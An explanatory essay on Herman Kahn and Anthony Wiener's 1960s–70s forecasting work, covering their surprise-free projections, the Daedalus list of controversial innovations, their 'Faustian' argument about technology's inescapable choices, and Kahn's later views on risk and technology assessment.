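# Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener on the Dangers of Technology

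## Who were Kahn and Wiener, and where did they write about the dangers of technology?

Herman Kahn (1922–1983) and Anthony J. Wiener (1930–2012) were American researchers at the Hudson Institute, a policy research organisation in New York State. In the 1960s they helped turn long-range forecasting into a profession. They are best known for *The Year 2000* (1967), a 431-page book about what the world might look like at the end of the century. They also wrote about how new technology might harm the societies that adopted it, most directly in the essay "Faustian Powers and Human Choices: Some Twenty-First Century Technological and Economic Issues". The title refers to Faust, the scholar of German legend who makes a pact with the Devil for knowledge and power. A Faustian power here means a capability that brings large benefits but commits its users to consequences they may be unable to control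 or undo.

The essay, the book and a shorter article are separate texts that came out of the same years of work. Kahn and Wiener wrote the article for *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the journal *Daedalus*.

### The two authors

Kahn was a physicist and mathematician who became known for his work on nuclear strategy. From 1948 he worked at the RAND Corporation, the research organisation that served the US Air Force. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) was, according to the Hudson Institute's biography *Herman Kahn*, the first systematic analysis of the possible effects of a nuclear war and of a government's strategic options in one. He left RAND in 1961 to co-found Hudson. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, dates his turn from military strategy to "futurology" to the mid-1960s. Kahn later had a reputation as a technological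 optimist because he spent much of the 1970s disputing forecasts of scarcity and collapse. That reputation is fair but incomplete, because he had also spent more than a decade studying what nuclear weapons could do to a country. He was still writing about nuclear war in *Thinking about the Unthinkable in the 1980s*, one of his last books.

Readers sometimes confuse Anthony Wiener with Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, but their work was unrelated. Anthony Wiener came to Hudson in its first summer, 1961, from a circle of Harvard Law School friends that included Max Singer, another of the founders, and he chaired the institute's Research Management Council. Under President Nixon he worked on urban policy as an aide to Daniel Patrick Moynihan. He then taught technology management at a New York engineering school and spent three decades as an associate editor of the journal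 *Technology in Society*. In *Hudson Institute Mourns the Loss of Founding Member Anthony J. Wiener*, Singer recalled that Kahn had a knack for making ideas sound wild or outrageous, and that Wiener would explain the same ideas as following from facts people already accepted. It is therefore risky to credit either man alone with a passage they both signed.

### The Commission on the Year 2000

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society in Massachusetts, prompted Kahn and Wiener's joint work. In January 1964 Lawrence K. Frank, a social psychologist and retired foundation official, sent the Academy's president a memorandum. He expected large-scale changes to unsettle family life, morals and political institutions, and he wanted a commission to write an "Agenda for the Year 2000" as a first step towards a new social philosophy. The Academy set up the Commission on the Year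 2000 with money from the Carnegie Corporation and asked Daniel Bell, a sociologist at Columbia University, to chair it.

Bell doubted that a committee could write a philosophy. His own, more practical complaint was that successive American administrations had "discovered" poverty, urban decay and air pollution years after researchers had seen them coming. He wanted the Commission to spot problems early enough for governments to have a choice about them.

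The members, Kahn among them, first met on 22–24 October 1965. Afterwards they split the work on forecasting in two, as Bell recounts in *Daedalus*. Kahn and his Hudson colleagues agreed to write papers on "alternative worlds" and to extend basic statistics such as population and national income to the end of the century. A second group, which included the economist Wassily Leontief and the political scientist Fred Charles Iklé, wrote papers on why such forecasts go wrong. So Kahn and Wiener's projections had critics inside the project from the start. (Singer, writing almost fifty years later, put Kahn's agreement to do the study at "about 1963", but Frank did not propose the Commission until the following January.)

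The Academy printed a selection of the Commission's papers in the summer of 1967. Kahn and Wiener contributed the 28-page "The Next Thirty-Three Years: A Framework for Speculation". In its first endnote they announced a book for that October, which Macmillan published as *The Year 2000*, with an introduction by Bell. *Time* reviewed the book and called Kahn and Wiener "two professional prophets".

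Danger was part of the Commission's brief, though not a large part. Bell's summary of the first meeting lists six aims, one of which was to forestall some developments altogether, such as the spread of nuclear weapons. By the end he conceded that the members had held no sustained discussion of particular technologies, partly because they disliked the popular fuss over gadgets. They arranged a one-day conference on the subject in December 1966 and then created new working parties on science and society, the computer, and biomedicine. The first of these was to consider cases in which a new technology's indirect effects outweigh its expected benefits. Kahn and Wiener had been more willing to discuss particular technologies. Their article lists one hundred likely innovations and singles out twenty-five as controversial.

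### How they made their projections

Kahn and Wiener began with what they called the basic, long-term multifold trend, a bundle of tendencies in Western society, most of which they traced back for centuries. It has thirteen parts:

- a more worldly and empirical culture (their word, borrowed from the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin, was "sensate")
- middle-class, bureaucratic and "meritocratic" elites
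- the accumulation of scientific and technological knowledge
- the institutionalisation of change, especially through organised research
- worldwide industrialisation
- affluence and, more recently, leisure
- population growth
- a shrinking share of work in farming, mining and the like
- urbanisation
- literacy and education
- increased capability for mass destruction
- a faster tempo of change
- the spread of all these tendencies around the world

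They thought all thirteen tendencies were very likely to continue together for at least another thirty-three years. The eleventh, the power to destroy cities, matters most for their later warnings. They held that the tendencies share a common set of sources in the rationalisation and secularisation of society. On that view, this destructive power comes from the same habits of mind and institutions as schools, medicine and rising incomes, so a society could not easily reject it and keep the benefits.

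Kahn and Wiener next divided the twentieth century into thirds and asked what a sensible forecaster would have expected in 1900 and in 1933. The first third brought a world war, the fall of five major dynasties, the Russian Revolution and the Great Depression. The second brought another world war, mass murder on an extraordinary scale, the end of the colonial empires and the Cold War. They judged that no individual or research group would have predicted most of this.

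Kahn and Wiener made what they called a "surprise-free projection", which starts from current trends and assumes no major shocks. It also takes into account what theory and evidence at the time led forecasters to expect. For example, extending the current trend in world population gave about 7.2 billion people in 2000, but their surprise-free projection was 6.4 billion. They used such projections to describe a "Standard World" and eight "canonical variations" on it. Nations cooperate more closely in some variations, are more inward-looking in others, and are in greater disarray in the rest.

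Kahn and Wiener repeatedly denied that they were predicting their "surprise-free" projection would come true, although the name suggests it. In a passage of the book that Muehlhauser quotes, they asked the reader to imagine a thousand things that could happen. The surprise-free projection could be the "most probable" of these and "still be quite improbable", with a probability of much less than one in a hundred.

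In an invented example, the surprise-free projection has a 0.5 per cent chance, and the other 999 outcomes share the remaining 99.5 per cent equally, so each has a chance of about one in a thousand. The projection is five times as likely as any other outcome, but the odds against it are 199 to 1.

A forecast that combines many assumptions is less likely to come true than any one of them. If each of the thirteen trends had a 90 per cent chance of lasting until 2000, and the chances were independent, the chance of all thirteen lasting would be only about one in four. Kahn and Wiener thought the trends reinforced one another, which would raise that figure. But the Standard World also includes assumptions about the growth of particular countries, frontiers and the absence of war, and each of these lowers it.

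Kahn and Wiener thought a surprise-free projection was worth making even though it was probably wrong, because a forecaster has to start somewhere. When no course of events stands out as likely, he is like Buridan's ass, the donkey in the philosophers' puzzle that starves between two equal heaps of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. A projection starts the discussion and gives sceptics something definite to disagree with. In the next article in *Daedalus*, Iklé used the same donkey to warn that people who make a prediction only to escape indecision may have to invent a difference between futures where they can see none. Muehlhauser points out that it is unfair to call the projections bad forecasts for failing to come true, because Kahn and Wiener never said they were likely. He treats the hundred innovations as real predictions, since Kahn and Wiener expressed high confidence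 in them.

Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free future had to exclude invasion, revolution, famine, depression, cheap "doomsday" machines and any deeply upsetting psychological effect of new techniques. Many of the worst things technology might do therefore fall outside the Standard World by definition, so the book covers them elsewhere, including in a chapter on possible nuclear wars and another called "Other Twenty-First Century Nightmares". Other dangers, such as computers that pool everyone's personal records, could arise from expected trends without any shock. Since planners cannot know which future they will get, Kahn and Wiener wanted them to study a range of futures and build flexibility into their programmes.

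### The essay and Teich's reader

After the book came out, Kahn and Wiener took its gloomier themes to wider audiences. In March 1968 Wiener stood in for Kahn at a Democratic women's club in Washington and discussed what a newspaper report called the foreseeable "problems of progress". Ghosts of DC's *A Fascinating Look Back at the Democratic Women's Club in 1968* reproduces parts of that report. It adds that the book's twenty-first century looked more like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where people are controlled through comfort, than like the police state of George Orwell's *1984*.

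"Faustian Powers and Human Choices," from the same period, appears to have been first published in *Environment and Change: The Next Fifty Years* (Indiana University Press, 1968), edited by William R. Ewald. The library record for that volume confirms the publisher and year but doesn't list the chapters, so the essay's inclusion is probable but unconfirmed.

The essay reached students through an anthology edited by Albert H. Teich, a specialist in science policy. St. Martin's Press published the first edition, Teich's *Technology and Man's Future* (1972), at 274 pages. A longer second edition followed in 1977 and a third in 1981, both under the same title. The fourth edition was renamed *Technology and the Future* (1986), which can make the reprint awkward to trace.

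It is less clear which of these editions contained the essay. Catalogue entries for the early ones list page counts but not contents. The essay is absent from the seventh edition, Teich's *Technology and the Future* (1997), whose 26 pieces range from Leo Marx on progress to Sherry Turkle on identity and the internet. That edition still includes older writers such as Paul Goodman and E. F. Schumacher, so age alone does not explain the omission. An essay from 1968 would fit best in the editions of the 1970s, but that is a guess based on its date.

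Teich's introduction to the 1972 edition gives some idea of the book in which the essay appeared. In the excerpt reprinted in Gizmodo's *Technology and Man's Future (1972)*, he recalls believing as a child in a future of gleaming chrome, automated highways and a single pill in place of three meals. Later, he was struck by how little the adults around him had wanted any of it. They called it progress and assumed that only a fool would resist. He found the same attitude in the motto of the 1933 world's fair in Chicago: "Science finds – industry applies – man conforms." As he grew older, he began to wonder why this future kept resembling *Brave New World* or *1984*, and why nobody asked whether it would make people happier.

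This is only one editor's memory, but the publisher went on to issue at least six more editions, so it had evidently found readers for such doubts. Kahn noticed the change too. In *Technology and the Faustian Bargain*, written later with his Hudson colleagues Brown and Martel, he observed that science and technology had freed most people in the West from poverty, hunger and early death, but that some groups now saw them as a threat to civilisation itself.

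## Which dangers did they describe, and how was each supposed to arise?

Kahn and Wiener put many of their warnings into their *Daedalus* list of one hundred innovations, alongside cheap photocopying and automated grocery stores. They expected most readers to accept items 1 to 25 as progress. They called items 26 to 50 "clearly controversial", because many people would want governments to restrain or discourage such innovations. They included the last fifty because they found them interesting and wanted to show how easy such a list is to fill.

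They gave seven reasons why an innovation might be controversial:

- faster spread of nuclear weapons
- loss of privacy
- excessive power over individuals, whether governmental or private
- overcentralisation that is "dangerously vulnerable, deceptive, and degradable"
- new capabilities that are dangerous in themselves
- change too violent for people to adjust to smoothly
- decisions that nobody can avoid, but that are too complex and far-reaching to trust to anyone's judgement

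They did not say which of these reasons applied to which dangers, and most entries are a single line long, so the article names dangers much better than it explains them. Some of the missing causal steps are easy to infer, and contemporaries worked out others in detail.

The entries below are either dangerous in themselves or easy to misuse. The headings on the left are not Kahn and Wiener's.

| Danger | Among the "controversial" items | Elsewhere in the list |
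|---|---|---|
| Records and surveillance | 29: pooled or interconnected personal and business information; 30: new techniques for monitoring and controlling people and organisations | 11: worldwide high-altitude cameras; 57: automated universal credit, audit and banking; 91: punishment by surveillance instead of prison |
| Weapons | 26: widespread nuclear reactors; 27: nuclear explosives for mining and excavation; 36: cheap or excessively destructive weapons for central war; 37: counterinsurgency and perhaps insurgency techniques | 1: lasers, including destructive uses; 97: chemical and biological methods to trace or incapacitate people; 98: lethal chemical and biological warfare |
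| Control of behaviour | 33: propaganda and "educational" techniques; 34: electronic stimulation of the brain; 39: drugs for mood and personality; 42: genetic influence over a person's constitution; 47: "super-controlled" environments | 87: programmed dreams |
| The environment | 31: some control of weather or climate; 32: other experiments with the whole environment | |

Kahn and Wiener's "controversial" label is a poor guide to how dangerous something is. They applied it to birth control, synthetic food and better medical care for poor countries, but not to item 98, "new and possibly very simple methods for lethal biological and chemical warfare". They also conceded that their examples of progress could do harm. Lasers might make missile defence effective enough to speed up the arms race, and better tropical farming could shift economic and military power.

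The mixture affected how people read the list. In August 1967 the New Zealand Press Association's *Year 2000*, a report taken from the New York Times News Service, picked out the pocket telephone, home computers, programmed dreams and artificial moons. Its headline included the phrase "Disappearance Of Privacy", but that warning came from another contributor to the journal.

### Computerised records

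Item 29 is the "extensive and intensive centralization (or automatic interconnection)" of past and current personal and business information in fast computers. In 1967 an American's tax return, school record, medical notes and arrest record lay in different offices, mostly on paper. An investigator had to write to or visit each office to gather them, and few people were worth the trouble, which protected privacy even where the law did not. Cheap storage lets an office keep old records it would once have thrown away. A computer can search them in seconds, and if two offices use the same identifying number, it can match their files without a clerk.

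Joining files can also reveal something that no single file contains. Suppose that in a city of a million people, 10,000 buy a certain medicine, 10,000 belong to a certain club and 10,000 took a certain train. None of these facts alone identifies anyone, but if they are unrelated, only about one person in the city will fit all three.

Americans were already arguing about a case of this kind. In the mid-1960s, economists and federal officials proposed a National Data Center, which would pool statistics from separate government agencies so that researchers could use them together. The law professor Arthur Miller attacked the plan in the *Atlantic* in November 1967, a few months after the *Daedalus* issue appeared. In the extracts in Boing Boing's *Dangers of a giant national database*, he works through the steps that Kahn and Wiener left out.

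Miller thought computers were improving so fast that no sharp line between a statistical system and an intelligence system could last. Even an innocent centre could therefore give officials a "foot in the door". He also expected pooled records to become both less accurate and more trusted. Each new entry is another chance for a clerk or a machine to make a mistake, but a long file looks impressive, and someone who believes computers are infallible is unlikely to check it. Since the computer would keep every record, people could not count on an old misfortune being forgotten.

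Miller was arguing a case, and his prediction about officials depends on them behaving badly. His point about errors is harder to dismiss because it holds even if officials mean well, although pooling records can also expose mistakes when two agencies' entries disagree. The point about errors also suggests what Kahn and Wiener may have meant by "deceptive" overcentralisation. If every office relies on the same file, a false entry misleads all of them, and none has a separate record to check it against.

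Others in the same issue of *Daedalus* worried about privacy. Harry Kalven, a law professor at the University of Chicago, wrote that by 2000 technical inventiveness might have turned the whole community into "the equivalent of an army barracks". In the passage that the New Zealand Press Association carried, he imagined someone making a fortune by renting out rooms to be alone in, by the month or the hour. Bell put more of the blame on crowding. He described privacy as part of the "insulating space" that people lose when they live closer together and deal with one another more often. He also expected a national computer system with tens of thousands of terminals in homes and offices, but he thought it would change organisations and intellectual life more than daily routines.

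Miller gave the same warning and argued it more fully, but Kahn and Wiener saw the problem more broadly. Miller was fighting the National Data Center, a government project that Congress could refuse to fund. The words "or automatic interconnection" in Kahn and Wiener's item 29 allow for separate computers that exchange records without a centre, so defeating the project would not have removed the danger. Kahn and Wiener also included business records, and they worried about private as well as government power over individuals.

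### Surveillance

Pooled records consist mostly of what people have already told some institution. Item 30 adds new and "possibly pervasive" ways of watching them directly. Whether surveillance can be pervasive depends largely on how much human labour it takes. Listening to one telephone line for all 168 hours of the week takes just over four people working forty hours each, so a million lines would take 4.2 million listeners. No police force could pay that many, so the police have to choose their targets and leave most people alone.

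Now suppose a machine listens to all million lines and passes on one hour in every thousand. About 4,200 people could review those hours, which a large police force could manage. These figures are invented, but they show why automation matters more than a better microphone, which helps the police with people they already suspect. Automatic sorting makes it practical to listen to everyone else.

Miller imagined a similar system for the post. In a passage that Gizmodo (2013) reprinted, he warned that optical scanners, which could read print or handwriting quickly, might be used to monitor people's mail. A computer would then transfer the contents to each person's file in the National Data Center. He thought the centre's existence might encourage officials to try such methods, since it would give them somewhere to store the results.

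Some of the tools on Kahn and Wiener's list would have been adopted for other reasons. They expected high-altitude cameras to help with mapping, prospecting and the census (item 11). Automated banking (item 57) would be convenient but would also leave a record of every payment. Item 91, "flexible penology without necessarily using prisons", would replace imprisonment with "modern methods of surveillance, monitoring, and control". Offenders might prefer this, and it could be cheaper for the state, but the same equipment would work just as well on people who had committed no crime. Kahn and Wiener marked none of these three items as controversial.

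### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Kahn and Wiener put nuclear proliferation first among their reasons for concern, and two of the relevant items on their list are civilian technologies. A power reactor (item 26) turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which engineers can separate and use in a bomb. A country that buys reactors and trains people to run them is therefore closer to being able to build a weapon. Nuclear explosives for digging and mining (item 27) bring it closer still, because they can also be used as weapons.

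The Commission on the Year 2000 had discussed an example at its first meeting, according to the transcript in *Daedalus*. In 1953 the United States began Atoms for Peace, a programme to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries. Iklé described it as an attempt to deal with proliferation that had made the problem worse, and said it had put Israel far ahead. Harold Orlans, another participant, replied that nothing could have delayed the spread of nuclear weapons by more than a year or two. Kahn sided with Iklé, saying that experts had predicted the programme would spread weapons but the people promoting it "never bothered to check this possibility". By his account, the harm was unintended but foreseeable. Orlans may still have been right that a better policy could have achieved little.

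Countries also needed a reason to want the bomb, and Kahn and Wiener thought prestige was one. They quoted an Indian who said the century's two epochal events for Asia were Japan's defeat of Russia in 1905 and China's bomb, the latter because it showed that Asia could equal the West in advanced military technology. They also observed that Japan, Russia, Germany and Italy, the countries closest to catching up with the leading industrial powers, had caused the serious instability of the century's first half. They thought the same might happen with other countries in the next sixty-six years. If so, the worldwide industrialisation they forecast would make weapons easier to build in the countries where they most feared trouble.

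Item 36 combines two dangers: weapons for central war (the strategists' term for a war in which the great powers attack each other's homelands) that are "cheap and widely available", and ones that are "excessively destructive". Cheap weapons increase the number of governments able to start a catastrophe, while more destructive ones increase the damage each can do. Kahn and Wiener listed cheap weapons for central war among areas where innovation was almost certain, yet their surprise-free projection ruled out "nuclear 'six-gun' weapons technology", apparently meaning a nuclear weapon as easy to get as a revolver in the Old West. This is not a strict contradiction, because item 36 joins the two kinds of weapon with "or", and more destructive weapons alone would satisfy it.

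Chemical and biological weapons could avoid some of the obstacles that slow the spread of nuclear weapons, which require scarce material and a large industrial plant. If item 98's "very simple methods" existed, a poor state or a small group might be able to make chemical or biological weapons without either. Kahn and Wiener did not say who they thought would use these methods. Item 97 covers milder agents that the police or the army could use to "identify, trace, incapacitate, or annoy people", so it concerns surveillance as much as war.

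The article gives no odds of nuclear war. In *The Year 2000*, a talk at Tufts University with the same title as the book, Kahn said that since 1962 he had expected the next decade to be fairly safe, though with less confidence every year. The host who introduced him attributed to him a calculation in which a risk of one in fifty becomes a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war by 2000. If that risk is annual and the years are independent, it accumulates to 49 per cent over thirty-three years, so a danger that is small in any one year can become about as likely as not within a generation.

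### Drugs and the control of behaviour

Several entries concern ways of changing what people feel and do. Item 39 is a new range of drugs to control "fatigue, relaxation, alertness, mood, personality, perceptions, and fantasies". Item 34 is direct electronic communication with the brain and electronic stimulation of it. Item 33 groups propaganda with "educational" techniques, and the quotation marks are Kahn and Wiener's. They expected both public and private bodies to use these methods, which would include governments and advertisers.

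The risk depends on who decides to use the technique. A tired driver who chooses to take a pill to stay awake benefits from it. But if an employer expects every driver to take it, those who refuse may lose their jobs, and the pill becomes a means of control even though no one is forced to take it. Drugs that improve mood can also make a bad situation bearable and so remove the pressure to change it, as in *Brave New World*.

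Kahn and Wiener also shared this concern with the psychiatrist Gardner Quarton, who contributed an essay to *Daedalus* called "Deliberate Efforts to Control Human Behavior and Modify Personality". They returned to the subject in *The Year 2000*, with a section on "The Biological Manipulation of Man" and another on "Social Controls" in the chapter on nightmares.

Genetic control (item 42) differs from drugs because the person it changes cannot be asked first. The ability to choose a child's sex (item 40) may create a decision that nobody can avoid, because once the technique exists, a government that does nothing has in effect allowed it.

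### The environment, work and intelligent machines

Kahn and Wiener's environmental entries concern interventions so large that nobody can opt out of them. Item 32 includes radioactive carbon from nuclear explosions, the growing output of carbon dioxide, and American projects such as West Ford, which put copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. They did not explain what harm they expected. Bell described a smaller case of unintended harm elsewhere in *Daedalus*. Industry was drawing fresh water from the rivers that feed Delaware Bay faster than the rivers could replace it. Sea water moved further in and brought a parasite with it, and the oysters began to disappear.

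Automation in management and production (item 28) could cause a different kind of disruption, which would come from the technology working as intended. According to the New Zealand Press Association, Kahn told the Commission that the free time Americans would have by 2000 could be "catastrophic", because an American with leisure was "a man at loose ends". He thought Americans would need a generation longer than Europeans to get used to it. In the article, he and Wiener expected the values attached to work and achievement to weaken in a rich society, and thought people might respond with "an intensified alienation" and a search for purpose.

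Kahn and Wiener expected computers to help with translation, teaching, medical diagnosis and crime detection, and to serve "to some degree, as a general intellectual collaborator" (item 76). They left this entry out of the controversial group and did not mention the possibility that intelligent machines might escape human control. The dangers from computers that they named in the article came from the people and institutions that would use the machines.

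## Why did they call technology's powers Faustian, and what choices did they think remained?

People wanted most of the things that worried Kahn and Wiener. A country orders reactors because it needs electricity, and a bank pools its records so that it can lend faster. Kahn and Wiener built an argument on this in a companion version of their essay, subtitled "New Issues for the Educational System", which they wrote for the US Office of Education as part of the Hudson Institute's *Ancillary Pilot Study for the Educational Policy Research Center Program* (1968). A footnote lists the better-known version as in press for Ewald's volume.

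### How the argument works

Wiener and Kahn started from a habit of mind they called "manipulative rationality", the calculated rearrangement of physical objects, institutions, other people and even our own bodies and minds for worldly purposes. No society is completely rational in this sense; they pointed out that builders in the American South still put up steep roofs designed to shed snow. But they thought the modern West had gone much further than traditional societies and had made change routine by organising research.

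Technology's powers meet real wants. Wiener and Kahn thought overcoming scarcity and helplessness before nature was clearly worthwhile. They called these successes "Promethean accomplishments", after the Titan in Greek myth who stole fire for mankind, and considered them mixed blessings but on the whole a cause for satisfaction.

The trouble comes from technology's successes. Better hygiene, medicine and food keep more infants alive, so the population grows and people crowd into cities for work. Elsewhere in the essay, Wiener and Kahn said they could imagine a world so overcrowded that techniques for monitoring and controlling people would be essential. Taken together, these remarks describe how steps that each seem reasonable to the people taking them could lead to a surveillance that nobody chose.

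The remedies are often further technologies, which can work against each other. Wiener and Kahn took an example from the biologist Barry Commoner. Detergents contain phosphates, which feed algae in lakes. Sewage plants turn organic waste into inorganic salts, which engineers had thought they could safely release. The algae turn these salts back into organic matter, then die and pollute the water, undoing the sewage treatment.

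A society also cannot go back to not having the power. The *Daedalus* list already included decisions too far-reaching to trust to anyone, and in the essay Wiener and Kahn wrote that such choices "become inescapable once these new capabilities have been gained". Their best illustration is Project Stormfury, in which the US Weather Bureau and the Navy tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding them with silver iodide. If an agency learned to steer storms, it could turn one away from a city towards a thinly populated coast. It would then be choosing who suffered even if it left the storm alone, whereas nobody would have been responsible for that choice before the agency could steer storms.

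The choices are "inescapable" in the sense that a government that can build something has to decide whether to build it, but it can still decide against it. In Wiener and Kahn's own example, the US Defense Department considered putting a giant reflector into orbit to light the jungles of Vietnam at night. Astronomers objected, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found no scientific value to match the cost and nuisance, and the government dropped the idea, at least for the moment. Their argument therefore shows that societies will face more and harder decisions, without showing that they will use every new power.

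### What they advised in 1968

Wiener and Kahn described themselves as "on the whole optimistic" and did not want research to stop. They wanted governments and scientists to anticipate the worst consequences and compensate for them early. Where the effects of a technology were hard to assess, they wanted to slow its application until the effects were better understood. They distrusted specific rules and expected many of them to be mistaken.

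Kahn and Wiener also warned scientists that, because government paid for much of their research, a single major disaster might bring tight federal controls, which could damage science without protecting anyone. Planning in advance, they argued, might prevent planners from imposing something worse later.

Critics of Project West Ford, for example, feared that its needles, once in orbit, would be impossible to retrieve and might spoil some future scientific observation. The project's designers therefore chose an orbit from which the needles would fall back to earth within about three years. This made the first experiment reversible, though other countries might still launch needle belts of their own. Wiener and Kahn also liked precautions taken before engineers finalized a design, when changes are still fairly cheap. They cited research suggesting that a redesigned engine might soften the sonic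 boom of a supersonic airliner.

All of this depends on somebody seeing the danger in time, and Wiener and Kahn conceded that social policies often go wrong despite everyone's best efforts. They had also said that some choices were too large for fallible people, but they left those choices to such people because nobody else could make them. Their long-term answer was education, which would take a generation even if it worked. Schools designed for an age of scarcity taught thrift, discipline and technical skill, and Wiener and Kahn wanted them to prepare people to decide what to do with wealth, free time and technological power.

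### Wiener's bargain with the Devil

Wiener was more pessimistic in 1970, when Time's *Fighting to Save the Earth from Man* quoted him doubting technological cures for pollution. He compared technological man to Faust, forever pursuing the unattainable. The bargain with the Devil, he said, was that we would work out the consequences of whatever we did. Even if we were certain of solving every problem as it arose, we might still find that "our only remedies will create more of the same problems".

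Wiener worries that society may get no closer to being free of trouble even if its engineers never fail. This is a stranger worry than the usual fear that a problem will prove too hard.

If each remedy creates a new problem, the outcome depends on how serious the new problem is compared with the one it replaces. Suppose each is half as serious as the last. Counting the original problem as 1, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds 2, and the later problems soon become trivial. If each new problem is as serious as the last, the work never ends, and if each is worse, every remedy leaves society worse off. Wiener said only that remedies "may" have this effect, and he gave no reason to expect one ratio over another.

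The magazine's examples don't settle the question either. Egypt's Aswan High Dam trapped the silt that had fed the fisheries off the Nile delta, and Time reported that the sardine catch fell from 18,000 tons in 1965 to 500 tons in 1968. New irrigation also helped a snail that carries schistosomiasis, a disease of the liver and intestines. These are serious harms, but Time did not weigh them against the electricity and the extra farmland. President Nixon's $10 billion plan for sewage plants fits Wiener's remark more closely, because the plants were a remedy for pollution and would start much the same loop that he and Kahn described two years earlier.

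The comparison with Faust may have come more from Wiener than from Kahn. Wiener's name comes first on the 1968 version for the Office of Education, and its footnote lists another piece, "Faustian Progress", that he wrote alone. But this is weak evidence, because the two men worked so closely together.

### Kahn's answer in 1976

Kahn returned to Faust in 1976 with William Brown and Leon Martel, and used the story differently. In their retelling of Goethe's play, Faust buys powers he is compelled to use, and he will be damned forever if he stops going on to the next experience and the next project. They called the story a good analogy for "some formulations (not ours)" of society's predicament, but they agreed that mankind was in a process it probably could not stop safely.

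Kahn and Wiener objected to a general halt mainly for political reasons. Most of the world was still poor and wanted what the rich countries had. People would resist anyone who tried to deny it to them, so a halt would probably require extraordinarily repressive governments and a similarly repressive international system. They added that many opponents of growth already lived comfortably and had little to gain from more of it. That may have been true, but it doesn't show that these opponents were wrong about the dangers.

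The argument that stopping technology would require repression is stronger against a general halt than against limits on a particular technology. Kahn and colleagues partly allowed for this by naming nuclear proliferation as an exception to their case against slowing progress. The argument also leaves out a danger Kahn and Wiener had described in the 1960s, that continued progress could give governments too much power. If progress makes surveillance cheap, a society that rejects the repression needed to stop technology might still become repressive.

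Kahn and colleagues recommended continuing with "caution and prudence", speeding up some technologies and watching for trouble, without slowing down generally. They put the odds at "five to one or better" that society would deal with all the serious long-term problems in due course, at a cost most people would accept.

Odds of five to one mean a one-in-six chance of failure, or about 17 per cent. Kahn and colleagues said "or better", so this is the most pessimistic figure in their range. They called the estimate intuitive and showed no calculation behind it. Failure here also covers much more than the end of civilisation, because it would include a serious problem that society solved through too great a sacrifice. Even so, few people would board an aircraft with a one-in-six chance of a serious accident. But Kahn and colleagues did not believe any other practical policy had a better chance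 of avoiding great tragedy, and that comparison matters more to their case than the odds do.

Kahn still held this view in 1982, when he was the Hudson Institute's director of research. He told *Design* magazine that the world should recommit itself to new technology, "not as a panacea, but certainly as sine qua non" (a necessity). He also sharply criticized health and safety legislators in the interview.

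### Who has to prove that a technology is safe?

By the 1970s many people wanted a formal technology assessment, a study of a technology's probable direct and indirect effects, before companies could sell anything new. In *Technological Innovation*, Kahn, Brown and Martel supported such studies but opposed making innovators prove that their products were safe. They had never seen an advance analysis complete enough to justify saying that all of a project's effects were understood. If governments demanded one, they thought, many important projects would never start.

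Kahn and colleagues distinguished mistakes of commission, where taking an action causes harm, from mistakes of omission, where failing to act does. Their example of a mistake of commission was the US Food and Drug Administration's 1969 ban on cyclamates, a group of artificial sweeteners, after rats that ate heavy doses for most of their lives developed bladder cancer. By 1976, Kahn and colleagues wrote, it had emerged that the researchers had tested cyclamates mixed with other chemicals, and later studies had failed to confirm the result. The ban had cost the food and drink industries an estimated $120 million and might have deprived people with diabetes of a useful product.

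To illustrate the danger of omission, Kahn and Wiener imagined a company trying to introduce aspirin as a new drug. Small amounts can cause bleeding in the stomach, larger ones can cause ulcers in some people, and scientists still knew little about how it worked. Kahn and Wiener thought regulators might well reject it, and patients would then miss out on one of the most useful drugs available without ever knowing it.

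Refusing to approve a good medicine can harm patients as much as approving it and then banning it, since they cannot buy it either way. Kahn and colleagues make the useful point that blame gives officials a reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a dangerous drug can be identified, while the people harmed by the lack of a good one usually go unseen.

The car was their hardest example. Kahn and colleagues thought the American authorities would never have approved it if an assessment in 1890 had correctly predicted that cars would one day kill more than 50,000 people a year and injure perhaps a million. Yet Americans had evidently decided to accept these deaths and injuries. Drivers in Bermuda kept to 20 miles an hour and had almost no fatal accidents, apart from those involving cyclists, and Americans could have adopted a similar limit if they had wanted one. Kahn and colleagues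 doubted that an assessment could have predicted what people would accept, let alone the car's effects on sexual behaviour in the 1920s or the car industry's part in winning the Second World War.

But speed limits show that a government has more choices than approval or prohibition. Kahn and colleagues themselves said that the national limit of 55 miles an hour, introduced to save petrol, was saving thousands of lives a year. An accurate forecast in 1890 might have led to safer roads and slower cars long before that. They also defended society's right to impose a risk if a majority thinks the benefits outweigh it and the risk is "of a more or less customary sort", but new technologies often bring risks that nobody is used to yet.

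This is in some tension with the advice Wiener and Kahn gave in 1968, which was to slow down applications wherever assessment was difficult. If a complete assessment is almost never possible, as Kahn and colleagues argued in 1976, that rule could slow down nearly everything. Wiener and Kahn were also kinder to alarmists in 1968. They thought campaigners had probably exaggerated the danger of chemicals in food, but that conditions would probably have become much worse without the exaggeration.

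### Do small risks add up?

An old objection to living with dangerous technologies is that any constant risk, however small, will eventually produce a disaster. Kahn and colleagues agreed that this was accurate but called it "almost frivolous", because conditions never stay constant for long enough. They thought people would probably be able to prevent genetic damage from radiation and chemicals within a century or so, so they saw no point in adding up the harm over the next hundred generations.

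They had a related argument about harm spread over time. Killing everyone in the next generation is plainly worse than killing a tenth of one per cent of each of the next thousand generations, even though the number of deaths is the same if the generations are of equal size. But the example doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because if everyone in the next generation dies there are no later ones. Much of what makes that outcome so terrible is the loss of all those later people, rather than the concentration of deaths in one generation.

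To test the reply about changing conditions, the table gives the chance of at least one disaster under different assumptions, treating each year as independent. All the figures for falling risks are invented.

| Chance of disaster in a year | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 2%, never changing | 49% within 33 years, 87% within 100 |
| 2% at first, halving every 20 years | 45%, however long one waits |
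| 1% at first, halving every 20 years | 25%, however long one waits |
| 1% at first, halving every 100 years | 77%, however long one waits |

The top row is close to the figure for nuclear war that the host credited to the Hudson Institute's director when he introduced Kahn at Tufts. The other rows show that Kahn and colleagues were right mathematically that a risk that keeps halving need never add up to certainty. But the total is reassuring only if the risk starts low and falls quickly. If the risk halves every 20 years, it can be no more than about 0.6 per cent in the first year for the total to stay within the one in six that their odds allow.

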